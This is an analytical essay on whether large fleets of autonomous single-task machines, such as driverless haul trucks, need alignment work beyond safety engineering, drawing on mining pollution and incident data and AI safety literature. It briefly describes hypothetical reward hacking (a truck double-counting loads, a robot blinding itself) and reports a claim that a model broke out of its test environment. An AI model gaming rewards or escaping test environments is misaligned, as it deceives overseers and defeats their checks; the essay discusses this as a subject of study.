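# Do large fleets of single-task machines need alignment work beyond ordinary safety engineering?

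## The question and the terms it uses

Driverless haul trucks, satellite-guided tractors, robotic weeders and seabed collectors are single-task machines, meaning that each does one job in one kind of place. Safety engineering is the long-established discipline of keeping such machinery from hurting people. Alignment, a newer area of artificial intelligence research, is roughly the problem of getting capable software to pursue the goals people intend. The question is whether fleets of single-task machines large enough to change a region or the planet would need alignment work in addition to ordinary safety engineering.

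Elkview, a steelmaking-coal mine in the Elk Valley of British Columbia, illustrates why the question arises. By about mid-2022, its then owner, Teck Resources, was running 42 driverless Komatsu trucks there, according to the trade magazine International Mining. To reach coal, a mine has to dig out and dump large amounts of other rock. Water passing through this waste rock picks up selenium and calcite and carries them into the river system. Selenium can be toxic to fish at high concentrations. Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Teck Coal Limited ordered to pay $60 million under the Fisheries Act* (2021) describes this process at two neighbouring mines. Teck's coal subsidiary pleaded guilty to releasing selenium-laden water from waste rock throughout 2012 and was ordered to pay $60 million, according to the Public Prosecution Service of Canada's *Teck Coal Limited to Pay $60 Million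 for Fisheries Act Violations* (2021).

Elkview, which was not part of that case, has also needed water treatment. Teck's *Elk Valley Water Quality Plan 2022 Implementation Plan Adjustment Overview* (2024) describes limits for selenium, sulphate, nitrate and cadmium at points throughout the valley, and reports that treatment capacity at the mine has doubled. The problem has since become international. On 1 December 2026, the International Joint Commission, through which Canada and the United States manage the waters they share, opened a draft study of the watershed to public comment (*International Elk-Kootenai/y Watershed Study Board Seeks Public Comment on Draft Report*, 2026). The study took more than two years and identifies Elk Valley coal mining as the largest source of water pollution in the watershed, as Lennie reported in *Coal mining in Elk Valley identified as major source of downstream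 pollution* (2026). Weiss covered the findings for an audience downstream in Montana in *Report details cross-border water pollution from Canadian coal mines* (2026).

Even if all 42 trucks work perfectly, hitting nothing and taking every load where the mine plan sends it, the selenium still reaches the river. The automation isn't to blame, since the same would happen with human drivers, and people have mined coal in the valley for more than 120 years, according to the B.C. government's *Mining in the Elk Valley*. An inspector who checked every part and line of code in one of these trucks would not find the harm, because it comes from the job the mine gave the truck and from how many times the truck does it.

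### Machines, tasks and limits

A *bounded task* is a job with a stated goal, place and set of permitted actions. Reuters' *China's CiDi eyes overseas sales of autonomous mining machines this year* (2026) describes a limestone quarry in China's Jiangsu province where twelve electric trucks have only one job, which is to carry rock to the crushers and recharge themselves.

A *fleet* is a group of machines that share software, communications or dispatch, and so can succeed or fail together. This sharing matters more than the number of machines. *Battery Electric Use Of China Autonomous Truck Solution Soar* (Edstrom, 2026) describes a coal mine where 120 battery-electric trucks use 28 charging points, and fleet software coordinates the charging. One bad schedule could idle dozens of trucks on the same afternoon, whereas if each truck had a driver who decided when to refuel, the drivers' mistakes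 would be separate and mostly harmless. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when a single event disables many machines at once.

A fleet reaches *planetary scale* when its machines together measurably change a regional or global stock, such as the water in an aquifer or the animal life of a stretch of seabed. A regional change is enough, so farm machines that measurably lowered one large aquifer would qualify.

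*Safety engineering* is the discipline of finding hazards, setting limits on them, and showing by analysis and test that a system stays within those limits. In a pit that mixes driverless trucks with ordinary vehicles, the most obvious hazard is a collision. The control system assigns each truck a path and shows it to other drivers on a screen, and the truck brakes if a vehicle enters that path. *Functional safety* is the part of the discipline that makes protective functions work with a stated reliability. The engineer has to state how rarely the truck's emergency brake will fail to respond, and support that number with more evidence than a successful demonstration.

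All such evidence holds only within an *operating domain*, the conditions of ground, weather, traffic and communications for which the makers designed the machine. Mines are an easy domain because, as Nordqvist (2026) notes in *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines*, the mine operator controls the roads, the traffic rules and the loading and dumping areas, restricts who may enter, and can train everyone who does. Even in a mine, conditions can fall outside the domain. Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024), in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, describe a 2017 incident in which an empty truck lost traction on a ramp, braked hard and slid into the roadside bank. Investigators thought the ramp had too much water on it, and found from the truck's data that it had "operated as designed". Hard braking suits a dry ramp, but may not have been the best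 response to a slide.

A *specification* is the statement, in code, rules or a training signal, of what a machine should do. For a satellite-guided tractor, it might be a line across a field, a speed and a working depth. A *side effect* is a change the machine causes that its specification neither requires nor forbids. For example, the tractor's wheels compact the soil, but its specification covers only the line, speed and depth.

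Selenium in the river is a side effect in this sense for the truck's software, but not for the mine as a whole, because the valley's water plan sets a limit on it. People who write rules for a mine can therefore catch a harm that the truck's software cannot represent. How far engineering methods can be extended to cover the whole mine is disputed.

*Oversight* is the ability of responsible people to see what machines are doing, understand it and stop it in time. Rio Tinto's staff monitor the company's trucks in Western Australia from Perth, some 1,500 kilometres away. CiDi, a Chinese firm that equips mining trucks to drive themselves, told Reuters that one operator can monitor around 100 trucks, and that the ratio can go higher. An operator can't watch that many trucks as closely as a driver watches the road, and so depends on the software to pick out the truck that needs attention. A problem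 that triggers no alarm may go unseen for a long time.

### Two senses of alignment

In its narrow sense, alignment means that a system pursues the goal its developers intended. This is often easy to achieve in software that follows hand-written rules. It is harder with *learned controllers*, whose behaviour comes from training on data or rewards, because the reward is only a stand-in for what the developers want.

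Suppose a company trains a truck controller by rewarding every tonne that crosses the scale at the crusher. The controller could learn to drive the same load over the scale twice, which would raise its score without delivering anything extra. The truck could do this with working brakes and still pass every collision test. Many of today's trucks have little opportunity for such behavior. Rio Tinto's, for example, follow predefined GPS routes.

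In the wide sense, a system is aligned only if its effects are also acceptable to everyone they touch. The usual terms are *direct alignment*, where the machine does what its operator wants, and *social alignment*, where what it does is also acceptable to the others it affects. A flawless truck at Elkview would be directly aligned, but whether it was socially aligned would depend partly on people in Montana who had no say in the haul plan.

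Using "alignment" in the wide sense risks treating every dispute over a mine or a farm as an alignment problem. Legislatures, courts and treaty bodies were handling such disputes long before vehicles became driverless. The $60 million penalty, for example, came under the Fisheries Act and relied on no theory of artificial intelligence. Anyone who wants to use the word this broadly needs to explain what it adds to environmental law. The explanation would have to identify something about machines in large numbers that existing institutions handle badly, such as their speed, their uniformity or how little human attention each one gets.

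### How large the fleets are

Haul trucks are the easiest of these machines to count. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues give 1,070 autonomous haul trucks in operation worldwide in 2022, 706 of them in Australia, and cite a forecast of more than 1,800 by the end of 2025. That forecast was much too low. According to Mining Technology, the world total rose from 2,080 in July 2024 to 3,832 in July 2025, and the publication then expected close to 5,000 by the end of 2030. The industry passed that figure four years early. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) puts the total at 5,684 in July 2026, with 3,843 in China. This count includes trucks that are only "autonomous-ready", so the number running without a driver may be much smaller.

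The world total may instead be larger, because the suppliers' own figures are higher than GlobalData's. CiDi had more than 1,700 vehicles across 30 quarries and coal mines by July 2026, mostly in China. Gonzalez (2026) reported in *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales* that the company had shipped more than 1,900 trucks by mid-August. EACON, which also works mainly in China, puts its installed fleet at around 3,500. Together the two firms have well over 5,000 trucks, compared with GlobalData's count of 3,843 for all of China. GlobalData may miss some mines, or the suppliers may count trucks that are not yet at work. If the suppliers are right, the world total is nearer 7,000.

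Fleets at individual sites have grown too. In July 2025 the largest was at China's Baishihu coal mine, with 420 trucks, and CiDi now describes large coal mines where up to 500 run at once.

No such fleet is yet planetary in scale. In China, which has the most driverless mining trucks, they make up roughly one mining truck in ten. Mining Technology's *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites* estimates the share at 4.2% across trucks, surface drills and underground loaders worldwide, including machines that are remotely controlled or only ready for autonomy. Komatsu is the strongest candidate by tonnage, since its driverless trucks have moved more than 11.5 billion tonnes of material. But they did so at mines spread over four continents, and trucks with drivers would presumably have moved much of the same rock. The pollution in the Elk-Kootenay watershed is regional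 in scale, but a whole coal industry produced it over many decades, and 42 trucks at one mine cannot account for it. The case for worrying about planetary fleets therefore rests on extrapolation. A count that has grown about fivefold in four years makes the extrapolation worth doing, but does not show that it is correct.

### What people propose to do with larger fleets

Such fleets might also grow outside mining. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (Papalia, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) describes where roboticists could help with climate change, across energy, buildings, transport, industry, land use and the Earth sciences. Some of its examples are familiar bounded tasks, such as lifting solar panels into place, inspecting power lines, precision farming and driving freight. The paper also counts some work that involves no robot as robotics, such as using the mathematics that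 steers an underwater vehicle to help balance an electricity grid.

The roadmap does not rank these directions by importance, feasibility or impact, on the grounds that a ranking would be "subjective and likely misleading". That is a fair choice for a paper meant to recruit researchers, but it makes the roadmap little help in predicting which fleets will become large. The roadmap also gives some reasons to doubt that they will. According to the roadmap, the bottleneck for renewable power at scale is grid connection, not construction, so a large fleet of panel-laying robots would not by itself speed up deployment much.

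The geographers Lockhart, Marvin and While (2023) approach the subject as critics in *Towards new ecologies of automation*. They spent about 18 months collecting academic papers, company websites and reports containing claims that robots could intervene in living or physical systems, and sorted the projects by purpose. Some projects, such as seabed mining robots or underwater drones that would tow kelp farms around the open ocean, open up places that people could not easily exploit before. Others tighten control over places already in use. Examples include robotic foresters whose maker says they can plant a hectare in under six hours, and drones that release sterile male mosquitoes, supposedly for $1 a hectare compared with $20 from the ground. The rest replace something that nature used to do, as with small flying robots that pollinate crops, or an underwater robot that finds and poisons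 coral-eating starfish on the Great Barrier Reef.

The three geographers selected projects by the claims made for them, so their survey describes ambitions more than working machines. They acknowledge that much of the activity is "niche or even speculative" and that the field is full of hype. Nautilus Minerals, the company behind one well-known set of seabed mining robots, no longer exists. Drone seeding firms have multiplied despite limited evidence that drone seeding works.

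Still, the study differs from the mining example because a starfish-killing robot's task is to change the reef, whereas a haul truck changes the river only as a side effect. The robot's specification has to define, at least partly, how a reef ought to be, which is much harder to write down than a route to a crusher. An error in that definition would directly affect the ecosystem, at whatever scale the fleet had reached.

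### Three kinds of trouble

When one of these machines does harm, it helps to ask what its operator would say on seeing exactly what happened.

A *failure* is a case where the operator would say that the machine broke or could not cope. For example, a sensor misses a parked vehicle, or a radio link drops and a truck stops in the wrong place. Safety engineering has traditionally dealt with such cases. Failure also includes cases where each part met its own design but the combination still went wrong, such as a truck sliding on a ramp, because nobody wanted that result. Fleet growth makes failure worse mainly through common causes, because a fault in shared software or a shared signal affects every machine that relies on it.

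If the trucks at Elkview ran perfectly, the operator would say they had done their job, but someone else would still complain. This is *harmful success*. Making the trucks more reliable does not reduce it and may make it worse, because a truck that never breaks down moves more waste rock. The obvious remedies are to limit the total amount of work or change the task, but people other than the truck's engineers usually make those decisions.

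The remaining possibility is that the machine's behaviour would baffle the operator. The machine is in good order and clearly competent, but it pursues a goal that nobody meant to give it, like the imaginary controller that drives one load over the scale twice. This is *pursuit of the wrong goal*, the problem most alignment researchers have in mind when they use the word "alignment". It can arise because the training signal poorly represented what the operator wanted, or because the controller learned a different goal that happened to earn the same reward in training. A machine that learned its behaviour from rewards has more opportunity to fail this way than a truck on a fixed route, which has almost none.

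## The arguments for and against relying on safety engineering

### What engineers have to know in advance

Steven Byrnes's essay *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* gives an unusually concrete account of what it takes to build systems that have to work the first time. Byrnes has researched AI safety full time since 2021. Before that he was a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built such systems, including guidance systems for submarine-launched nuclear missiles and a sensor for a probe that flew into the sun's corona. He did not do that work himself and says he is not really an expert on it.

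The account has three conditions. Engineers must know exactly what the system should do in every situation they care about. They must know the environment it has to work in, including temperatures, loads, vibrations and any adversaries. And they must understand its workings well enough to predict, from the tolerances of single parts up to overall performance, that it will do the job.

Engineers test a device mainly to check their understanding of it. A good test produces many measurements, which they compare with their model's predictions. A mismatch matters even if the device passes, because it means the model has left something out. The solar probe's builders could not test it inside the sun's corona, so they relied on radiation tests, thermal tests and their understanding of the device, and the probe worked.

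Safety engineering starts with a specification, and Byrnes thinks nobody can write one for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly software that can do whatever a capable person can. His example is an AI told to found and run a company as Jeff Bezos did. Nobody in 1994 could have written a specification for running a cloud computing business, because no such business existed, and an AI Bezos would be valuable because it did things nobody had thought to specify. He contrasts this with a sensor, which must report a quantity every so many milliseconds within stated limits on noise and drift, and a bridge, which must stay up and sway no more than a stated amount under stated traffic and wind.

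A haul truck is much more like Byrnes's example of a bridge than his example of Bezos. Its owner can specify the route, speed and stopping distance, and controls the roads. If hand-written rules steer the truck, an engineer can trace why it turned left. Byrnes does not draw this conclusion, since his subject is AGI, but his examples suggest that a bounded task might meet all three conditions: a known job, a known environment and a predictable machine. These conditions are therefore a fair test of whether ordinary safety engineering is enough for any fleet.

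A machine that is predictable enough can still fail outside its operating domain, as a truck did in 2017 when it slid on a wet ramp. In the discussion below his essay, Byrnes uses a similar case to distinguish reliability from robustness. A car might succeed 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry indoor track but only 10% of the time in cold rain.

The difference matters more for a fleet than for one car. Suppose 500 trucks each haul 20 loads a day. A controller that handles 99.99% of loads correctly will make about one mistake a day across the fleet, which a mine can plan for. But if the first heavy rain of the year creates conditions the controller's makers didn't test, all 500 trucks may go wrong in the same hour.

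Joshua Achiam, whom Byrnes introduces as OpenAI's head of mission alignment, thinks alignment researchers gave up on specifications too soon. In posts from 2021 and 2022 that Byrnes quotes, Achiam called rejecting other fields' safety practices one of the "dumbest mistakes" that very smart people have made. He wanted hundreds of pages setting out how a system should behave and how much error to accept in each area of application.

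Byrnes replies that making a list of prohibitions longer achieves nothing. A clever system that obeys only the letter of the list will find loopholes however long the list is, while a system that reliably obeys its spirit needs only one entry, "Don't do bad things."

The dilemma matters little for most fleets because it assumes a system that searches for loopholes. A truck on a predefined route doesn't search for them, and Achiam's advice is ordinary good practice for such a truck. A controller that learns from rewards does search, at least during training. Achiam's view would be seriously weakened if a fleet met a long and careful specification exactly and still did something its operator did not want.

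### What learning adds, and what happened in real accidents

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the best-known list of what machine learning adds to ordinary accident prevention. It defines an accident as a case where a designer had some task in mind and the resulting system did something harmful and unexpected. It acknowledges that this happens in almost every branch of engineering. It then describes five problems using an imaginary office cleaning robot, and the table adds hypothetical examples of fleet machines.

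| Problem | The cleaning robot of Amodei and colleagues | A fleet machine |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knocks over a vase because that is quicker | A weeder compacts the soil because its goal mentions only weeds |
| Reward hacking | Disables its own vision so that it finds no mess | A truck drives one load over the scale twice |
| Scalable oversight | Must treat a stray phone differently from a candy wrapper, but can seldom ask the owner | A seabed collector gets a biologist's verdict on its work once a year |
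| Safe exploration | Tries putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet | An excavator tries a steeper cut beside an unstable wall |
| Distributional shift | Applies office habits on a factory floor | A weeder meets a crop that was not in its training data |

Side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective. Oversight is a problem when it is impractical to check often what people really want. Unsafe exploration and errors under distributional shift can arise during learning even if the objective is right.

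Much of the list also applies to machines that don't learn. A hand-written controller can have side effects and meet conditions its makers didn't foresee. Reward hacking and unsafe exploration, however, occur only in machines that try things out and keep what scores well.

Amodei and colleagues acknowledge that each machine's designer could handle its side effects separately. They prefer a general solution because side effects are similar across tasks: knocking over furniture is bad whether a robot is painting or cleaning. But selenium in a river has little in common with compacted soil or a buried seabed animal, though the argument may still hold indoors. If the side effects of fleets keep proving this specific, a limit set by a hydrologist or a soil scientist will be more useful than a general theory of impact.

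Engineers may also be more familiar with reward hacking than the term suggests. A safety engineer who works on autonomous machines wrote in 2026 that engineers in the field already know specification gaming, the broader term for meeting the letter of an instruction while defeating its purpose, under other names. They write requirements as if for a brilliant, stubborn child who takes everything literally, the engineer says, and ask how a machine might satisfy each one in the dumbest possible way. The engineer does not think better rules are enough, and relies on narrow domains, layered controls and independent challenge. This account comes from one practitioner and describes no incident in detail. It gives more support to the claim that engineers expect the problem than to the claim that they can prevent it.

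*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), a workshop paper from 2020, applies the vocabulary to real incidents. Its examples for safe exploration are two fatal crashes. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing its path in Florida, and in March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. Neither car's software recognised what was in front of it. Each car had a person at the wheel because unfinished software can be expected to fail sometimes. The Tesla driver could have taken over but had come to rely on the system and did not. The Uber driver was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review their test drivers' behaviour but rarely did.

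Raji and Dobbe report that US investigators declared Uber's poor safety culture the official cause. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, more carefully reports that the investigators named the driver's role as the probable cause and Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. The point still holds in a weaker form, because the safety feature existed in both cars and the people around it did not make it work. A mine where one operator must watch 100 trucks has the same weakness.

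Their other cases have less to do with machinery. They illustrate side effects with a lawsuit over the Netflix Prize, in which the company exposed customers' private records to improve its recommendations. The company had reason to accept this harm to others unless the law stopped it. They illustrate oversight with a cancer-advice tool built on IBM's Watson, on which a Texas hospital spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented the use of patient records, so the tool drew on guidelines and journal articles instead, and no doctor became confident enough to use it on a patient.

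Raji and Dobbe conclude that AI safety needs a *socio-technical* framing, which covers the companies, operators, rules and affected people as well as the software. Their cases support this, but there are only a few, and they chose them to match the definitions, so the cases cannot show how common such causes are. The paper also leaves out reward hacking and distributional shift. Reward hacking is the item on the list closest to pursuit of the wrong goal, so the paper does little to show whether a wider kind of engineering could deal with wrong goals.

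Dobbe's later chapter describes what the wider kind of safety engineering would look like, using seven lessons from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety. One is that reliable software is not necessarily safe. Leveson traced nearly all the serious software accidents of two decades to flawed requirements, meaning that the code did what it was specified to do but the specification was wrong. Another is that systems drift toward higher risk as cost pressure weakens their defences, so someone has to keep checking them long after launch. Her hazard analysis method, STPA, covers unsafe commands and missing feedback as well as broken parts.

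In this approach, the person or machine controlling a process needs four things: a goal that includes the safety limits, a means of acting on the process, a way to observe it, and a model of how it behaves. The Elk Valley's selenium problem fits quite well. The goal includes the water plan's limits. The mine can treat water or dump less rock, and it can sample the river to observe the result. The model has to connect the rock dumped with the selenium downstream. None of this needs a theory of artificial intelligence, and the analysis can treat selenium like any other hazard, as long as somebody includes the river in it.

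The argument is weakest at that proviso. Designers can sensibly include only conditions over which they have some control, and Dobbe assigns the rest to regulators and other institutions. But there may be nobody in charge of the whole of a river that crosses a border, or of an aquifer under thousands of farms. Dobbe also concedes that the flexibility of AI systems makes it hard to write good models of what they control. Suppose a system safety analysis had covered a public harm, and the responsible bodies had enforced the limits it set. If a fleet still caused that harm, through behaviour nobody could have listed as unsafe, there would be a strong case that system safety was not enough.

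Some writers go further and treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) reject this view in *What Is AI Safety?*. They argue that the view has content only if safety engineering has its own methods and research counts as AI safety only to the extent that it uses them. That would exclude theoretical work on whether capable agents tend to seek power, and proposals to license AI models based on how much computation was used to train them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini instead count research as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems.

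Their objection assumes a fairly narrow idea of engineering methods. Dobbe's version already includes regulators, audits and incident reporting, and could easily include a licensing scheme. Defining AI safety by its aim also has an odd result for fleets. A weeder with a learned controller and a tractor with hand-written rules might compact the same soil, yet only the weeder's damage would clearly count as an AI safety problem. Harding and Kirk-Giannini are right that the label affects who gets funding and who gets heard on policy. But whether fleets cause any harm that engineering can't address depends on what the fleets do, not on the label.

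### Whose goals count

Byrnes's first condition covers every situation the engineers care about but doesn't specify which situations they should care about. One commenter on his essay remarked that nobody dismisses robust vehicle engineering because it fails to solve the effects of vehicles on society. Byrnes replied that he was worried about one car in the cold rain, not about how billions of cars change the world. A fleet could therefore meet all three of his conditions and still cause collective harm, such as polluting a river.

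*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) addresses this gap by distinguishing direct alignment from social alignment. Only social alignment takes into account *externalities*, which are effects on people who neither agreed to them nor received compensation.

In one example, a developer called Mark builds software to maximise engagement on a social network, and it increases political polarisation. If Mark is dismayed, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the software too narrow a version of what he wanted. If he finds out and carries on regardless, the failure is social, although the software and the damage are the same.

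Korinek and Balwit call a system socially aligned if its choices respect a *partial ordering*, meaning the rankings on which people broadly agree. They don't require more because no system can satisfy everybody. Among three options, for example, majorities may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which leaves no overall winner. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that this difficulty affects every method of combining people's rankings except letting one person dictate.

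Suppose a mine in a valley can treat its water, operate without treating it, or close. Nearly everyone may prefer treatment to no treatment but disagree about whether the mine should close. Operating without treatment would then violate social alignment, even if the mine's trucks drive well. People would still have to choose between treatment and closure through politics.

Most of the remedies that Korinek and Balwit propose are familiar from environmental law. They want impact assessments, bans on the worst uses, and taxes where a complete ban would go too far. They also want some rules to apply directly to AI systems as well as to their operators. Their best example of what the concept of alignment adds is surveillance. Governments watched only a few people when watching took a great deal of labour, so a law against mass surveillance became necessary only after software greatly reduced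 that labour.

Labour may have acted as an unwritten limit in fields and mines too. A farm that needed a driver for every tractor could work only so many hours. If driverless fleets remove such limits, they create a problem that existing law may not cover, and Korinek and Balwit's argument fully applies to them. But if laws written for crewed machines still work without amendment as the fleets grow, social alignment is mostly a new name for ordinary regulation. Selenium from Elkview is an example of a problem for ordinary regulation, since regulators already limit it.

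Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position: AI Must Become Planet-Centered, Not Just Human-Centered*, thinks that neither alignment research nor existing AI ethics goes far enough. Alignment researchers ask whether a system does what people intend, and Pérez-Ortiz wants them to also ask whether carrying out those intentions at scale would leave the planet's ecosystems and societies stable.

The argument uses an old distinction between *tame* problems, which have a settled goal and a clear measure of success, and *wicked* ones, where people dispute the goal and every attempted solution changes the problem. Turning the turbines of a wind farm to catch the most wind is tame. Reducing pesticide use with drones looks tame on a single field, where one can measure the chemicals saved, but the drones may also affect who farms the land. Small farmers mostly can't get the technology, so it may help large farms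 take over and spread the single-crop farming that needs so much pesticide.

According to studies that Pérez-Ortiz cites, automation cuts a self-driving car's operating emissions by 21% on average. It also makes travel less tiresome, so people travel between 2% and 47% more. If the saving applies to each mile, a 27% increase in travel roughly cancels it (1/0.79 ≈ 1.27), so the estimates range from a net cut in emissions to a net increase. Including manufacture and infrastructure, autonomous electric cars may emit about 8% more than ordinary electric ones.

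Economists call this a *rebound effect*, in which efficiency lowers the cost of an activity and people do more of it. This is the paper's most useful contribution to thinking about fleets. Its practical proposals, such as mapping the surrounding system before building and deciding in advance what would trigger a withdrawal, closely resemble Leveson's. But an engineer looking for hazards could easily miss a rebound, because no machine does anything unsafe.

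Pérez-Ortiz also predicts that, in wicked settings, AI systems built for efficiency or a narrow goal, without regard to wider feedback, are more likely to worsen instability than to reduce it, and intends this claim to be falsifiable. Testing it requires deciding beforehand which settings are wicked. Otherwise, any fleet that did some good could be dismissed afterwards as having worked on a tame problem. The paper's criteria are how well people understand the causes and how far they agree on the goals. By these criteria, the Elk Valley is only partly wicked, since the source of the selenium is fairly clear and the argument is over what to do about it. Evidence that several fleets with narrow targets had lowered total resource use in thoroughly wicked settings would count heavily against the claim.

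### Whether narrow machines stay narrow

Engineers can rely on the three conditions only while each machine keeps to its one job. Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that machines can remain this specialized even if AI surpasses human ability in every field. A large collection of *services*, each with a bounded task, can provide broad capability without one general agent. The collection can include services that develop new services at people's request.

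A translation system is the model example of a single-task machine. It might draw on deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but it would only turn one text into another. Training it harder for quality and efficiency would focus its computation more tightly on translation. Theorists have argued that almost any capable agent would have reason to preserve itself and gather resources. Drexler replies that those reasons come from goals that extend into the indefinite future. A task that ends when the text is finished, or the load is in the crusher, does not give a system those reasons.

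In a fleet of driverless trucks, developers build and test a stable product, the trucks run it, and no truck rewrites its own software. Drexler sees an advantage in pooling experience from a whole fleet, which for self-driving cars may mean millions of miles a day. But because the trucks share the same software, they are also more likely to fail from a common cause.

People may not leave the machines narrow. Drexler expects competition to push tactical decisions onto AI systems, because speed wins in markets and battles. He argues that the incentive to give up control of strategic decisions is weak, because they are slower and carry higher stakes, and people can evaluate advice before acting on it. He concedes that services will sometimes interact perversely and that unintended agent-like behaviour is a real concern.

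The usual counterargument is Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. It responds to an older proposal by Holden Karnofsky and mentions Drexler only in a list of links. Karnofsky proposed "tool AI" that works like Google Maps, ranking and displaying options but leaving the decision to a person. Branwen thinks such tools will lose out to software that acts on its own.

Part of the reason is economic. People would rather be taken to their destination than given directions. Keeping a human in the loop also slows a process down. If a person accounts for a fraction *f* of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*f* times faster (Amdahl's law). For example, if a trader takes up half the time of each trade, better software can at most double the firm's trading speed.

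The other part concerns learning. A record of a robot arm's random movements would probably contain no successful grip, so software that only studied the record could not learn to pick anything up, while an arm that tries, fails and adjusts can learn to do so. This is a serious point for physical machines, and it suggests that the best controllers will be ones that learned by acting.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, updates the economic argument by pointing out that AI companies are deliberately building agents because customers want them. The page also claims that training AI systems to be effective makes them more driven, whether or not the engineers want that. It cites OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The page's examples are language models, which have far more freedom than a system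 that drives a truck.

Branwen's argument and Drexler's conflict less than they seem to when applied to trucks. A driverless truck is already an agent in Branwen's sense, since nobody approves each turn. Economic pressure removed the driver, as Branwen would have predicted, but it left the job as narrow as before. Drexler's services can therefore be autonomous without having a broad purpose.

Amdahl's law also gives less reason to remove people further up the organisation. A truck that waited for a person's approval at every junction would move very slowly, but removing an engineer who spends two days on a plan that runs for a month would hardly speed up the mine.

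Apart from the pressure for speed, a mine might let software decide more if having it plan drilling, hauling and charging together produced better plans. Dispatch systems now assign trucks to shovels. If they came to decide how much rock to move and where to dump it, because mines that allowed this made more money, Drexler's optimism would look misplaced. If fleets grew for another decade while the machines' jobs stayed as narrow as they are today, Branwen's argument would still explain why machines had replaced drivers, but it would be no reason to expect the machines to take on broader tasks.

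## Driverless haul trucks in Western Australia

Driverless haul trucks are a fair test of ordinary safety engineering because they nearly meet Byrnes's three conditions and have been in commercial use since 2008. The first commercial fleets started in Chile and Australia, and iron ore mines in Western Australia's Pilbara region later adopted the trucks on a large scale.

More than 90% of Rio Tinto's trucks in the Pilbara now drive themselves, and BHP's South Flank mine runs 41 driverless trucks, the magazine MINE reported in August 2026. Hancock Iron Ore's Roy Hill mine finished converting all 78 of its trucks in late 2025. The converted fleet has moved more than 500 million tonnes of material, according to company figures in The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026).

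### How the trucks find their way

Before a truck can drive anywhere, people must survey the mine's roads, dumps and loading areas and map them in a virtual model, where every road has lanes with exact edges. The lanes into the crusher stay fixed, but those around an excavator change as it digs and can switch from one side of the machine to the other.

The control system then gives the truck an assignment, such as fetching a load from a particular excavator and tipping it at the crusher. As the truck drives, the system reserves a stretch of road ahead of it, called its *permission line*, which no other driverless truck may enter. The truck uses satellite positioning to steer within its lane, and it brakes if its body crosses the lane's edge.

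The map shows only what somebody has entered, so the truck also carries radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. These detect objects without identifying them. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) describes trucks that couldn't tell a tumbleweed from a road divider. When a truck stopped for an object, a person had to authorize the truck to continue.

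Dozers, graders, water carts and light vehicles still have drivers. Each carries equipment that broadcasts its position and a screen that shows the driver where nearby driverless trucks are about to go. The control system draws a virtual boundary around each of these vehicles, and a truck brakes if the boundary crosses its lane. A vehicle without the equipment may enter the trucks' operating area only with an escort that has it.

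All of this needs a wireless network, and a truck that loses its connection immediately brakes to a stop. Engineers call this *fail to safe*, meaning that when part of the system fails, the machine enters a state in which it is unlikely to hurt anyone. For a haul truck, that usually means standing still. But a loaded truck takes time to stop, and hard braking on a wet road may make it slide. A network fault can also stop many trucks at once, which makes it a likely common-cause failure.

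A truck that works this way is unlikely to pursue a wrong goal, but its specification includes the map, and the map can be wrong. Pascoe and colleagues found trucks using dump plans based on the wrong survey. Other trucks had reversed over banks of earth that nobody had entered into the virtual mine. The sensors had detected the banks and the trucks had stopped, but the way could look clear to a technician checking the system, and once someone overrode the stop, the truck continued.

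### Two figures from one mine

The study by Pascoe and colleagues is the most detailed comparison of driverless and crewed trucks at a single mine, which Burgess-Limerick and colleagues identify as BHP's Jimblebar. It covers the financial years 2014 to 2018, when the mine was changing from crewed to driverless trucks. The researchers read 1,223 incident reports, found 998 that involved a haul truck, and sorted those by type, by hazard and by whether a person was driving. Driverless trucks had 866 incidents per million hours of driving, about a tenth fewer than the 968 for crewed trucks.

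Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite the same study for a fall of more than 90% in the mine's incident rate. This figure combines both kinds of truck and compares the mine's rate in the first year, 589 incidents per million hours, with its rate in the last, 51, whereas the earlier figure compares the two kinds of truck over the whole period. A mine's overall rate can fall for many reasons besides automation, and almost all of this fall came in one year, from 540 in 2017 to 51 in 2018.

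A worse problem is that the study's numbers are inconsistent. Its average for the whole period is 921 incidents per million hours, but its highest yearly rate is 858, and an average can't be higher than every number that goes into it. The 2018 rate of 51 per million hours looks especially doubtful. According to the study, driverless incidents increased as crewed ones declined. If driverless incidents peaked in 2018, that year had at least a fifth of the 432 total, or 87. At the 2018 rate, 87 incidents would take 1.7 million hours of driving, but the rates for the two kinds of truck imply only about 1.1 million hours for all the years combined (432/866 + 566/968 ≈ 1.08).

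The yearly chart may count hours differently or contain a mistake, so the 90% fall is poor evidence about driverless trucks. The difference of a tenth is the better figure because it agrees with the study's own totals.

Even that figure hides a great deal, because the two kinds of truck had very different incidents.

| Type of incident | Crewed trucks | Driverless trucks |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 566 | 432 |
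| Injury to a driver or technician | 136 | 3 |
| Contact with another machine | 135 | 32 |
| Failure to give way to another truck | 74 | 0 |
| Slide, or departure from the lane | 20 | 190 |
| Possible collision picked up by the detection system | no such category | 135 |

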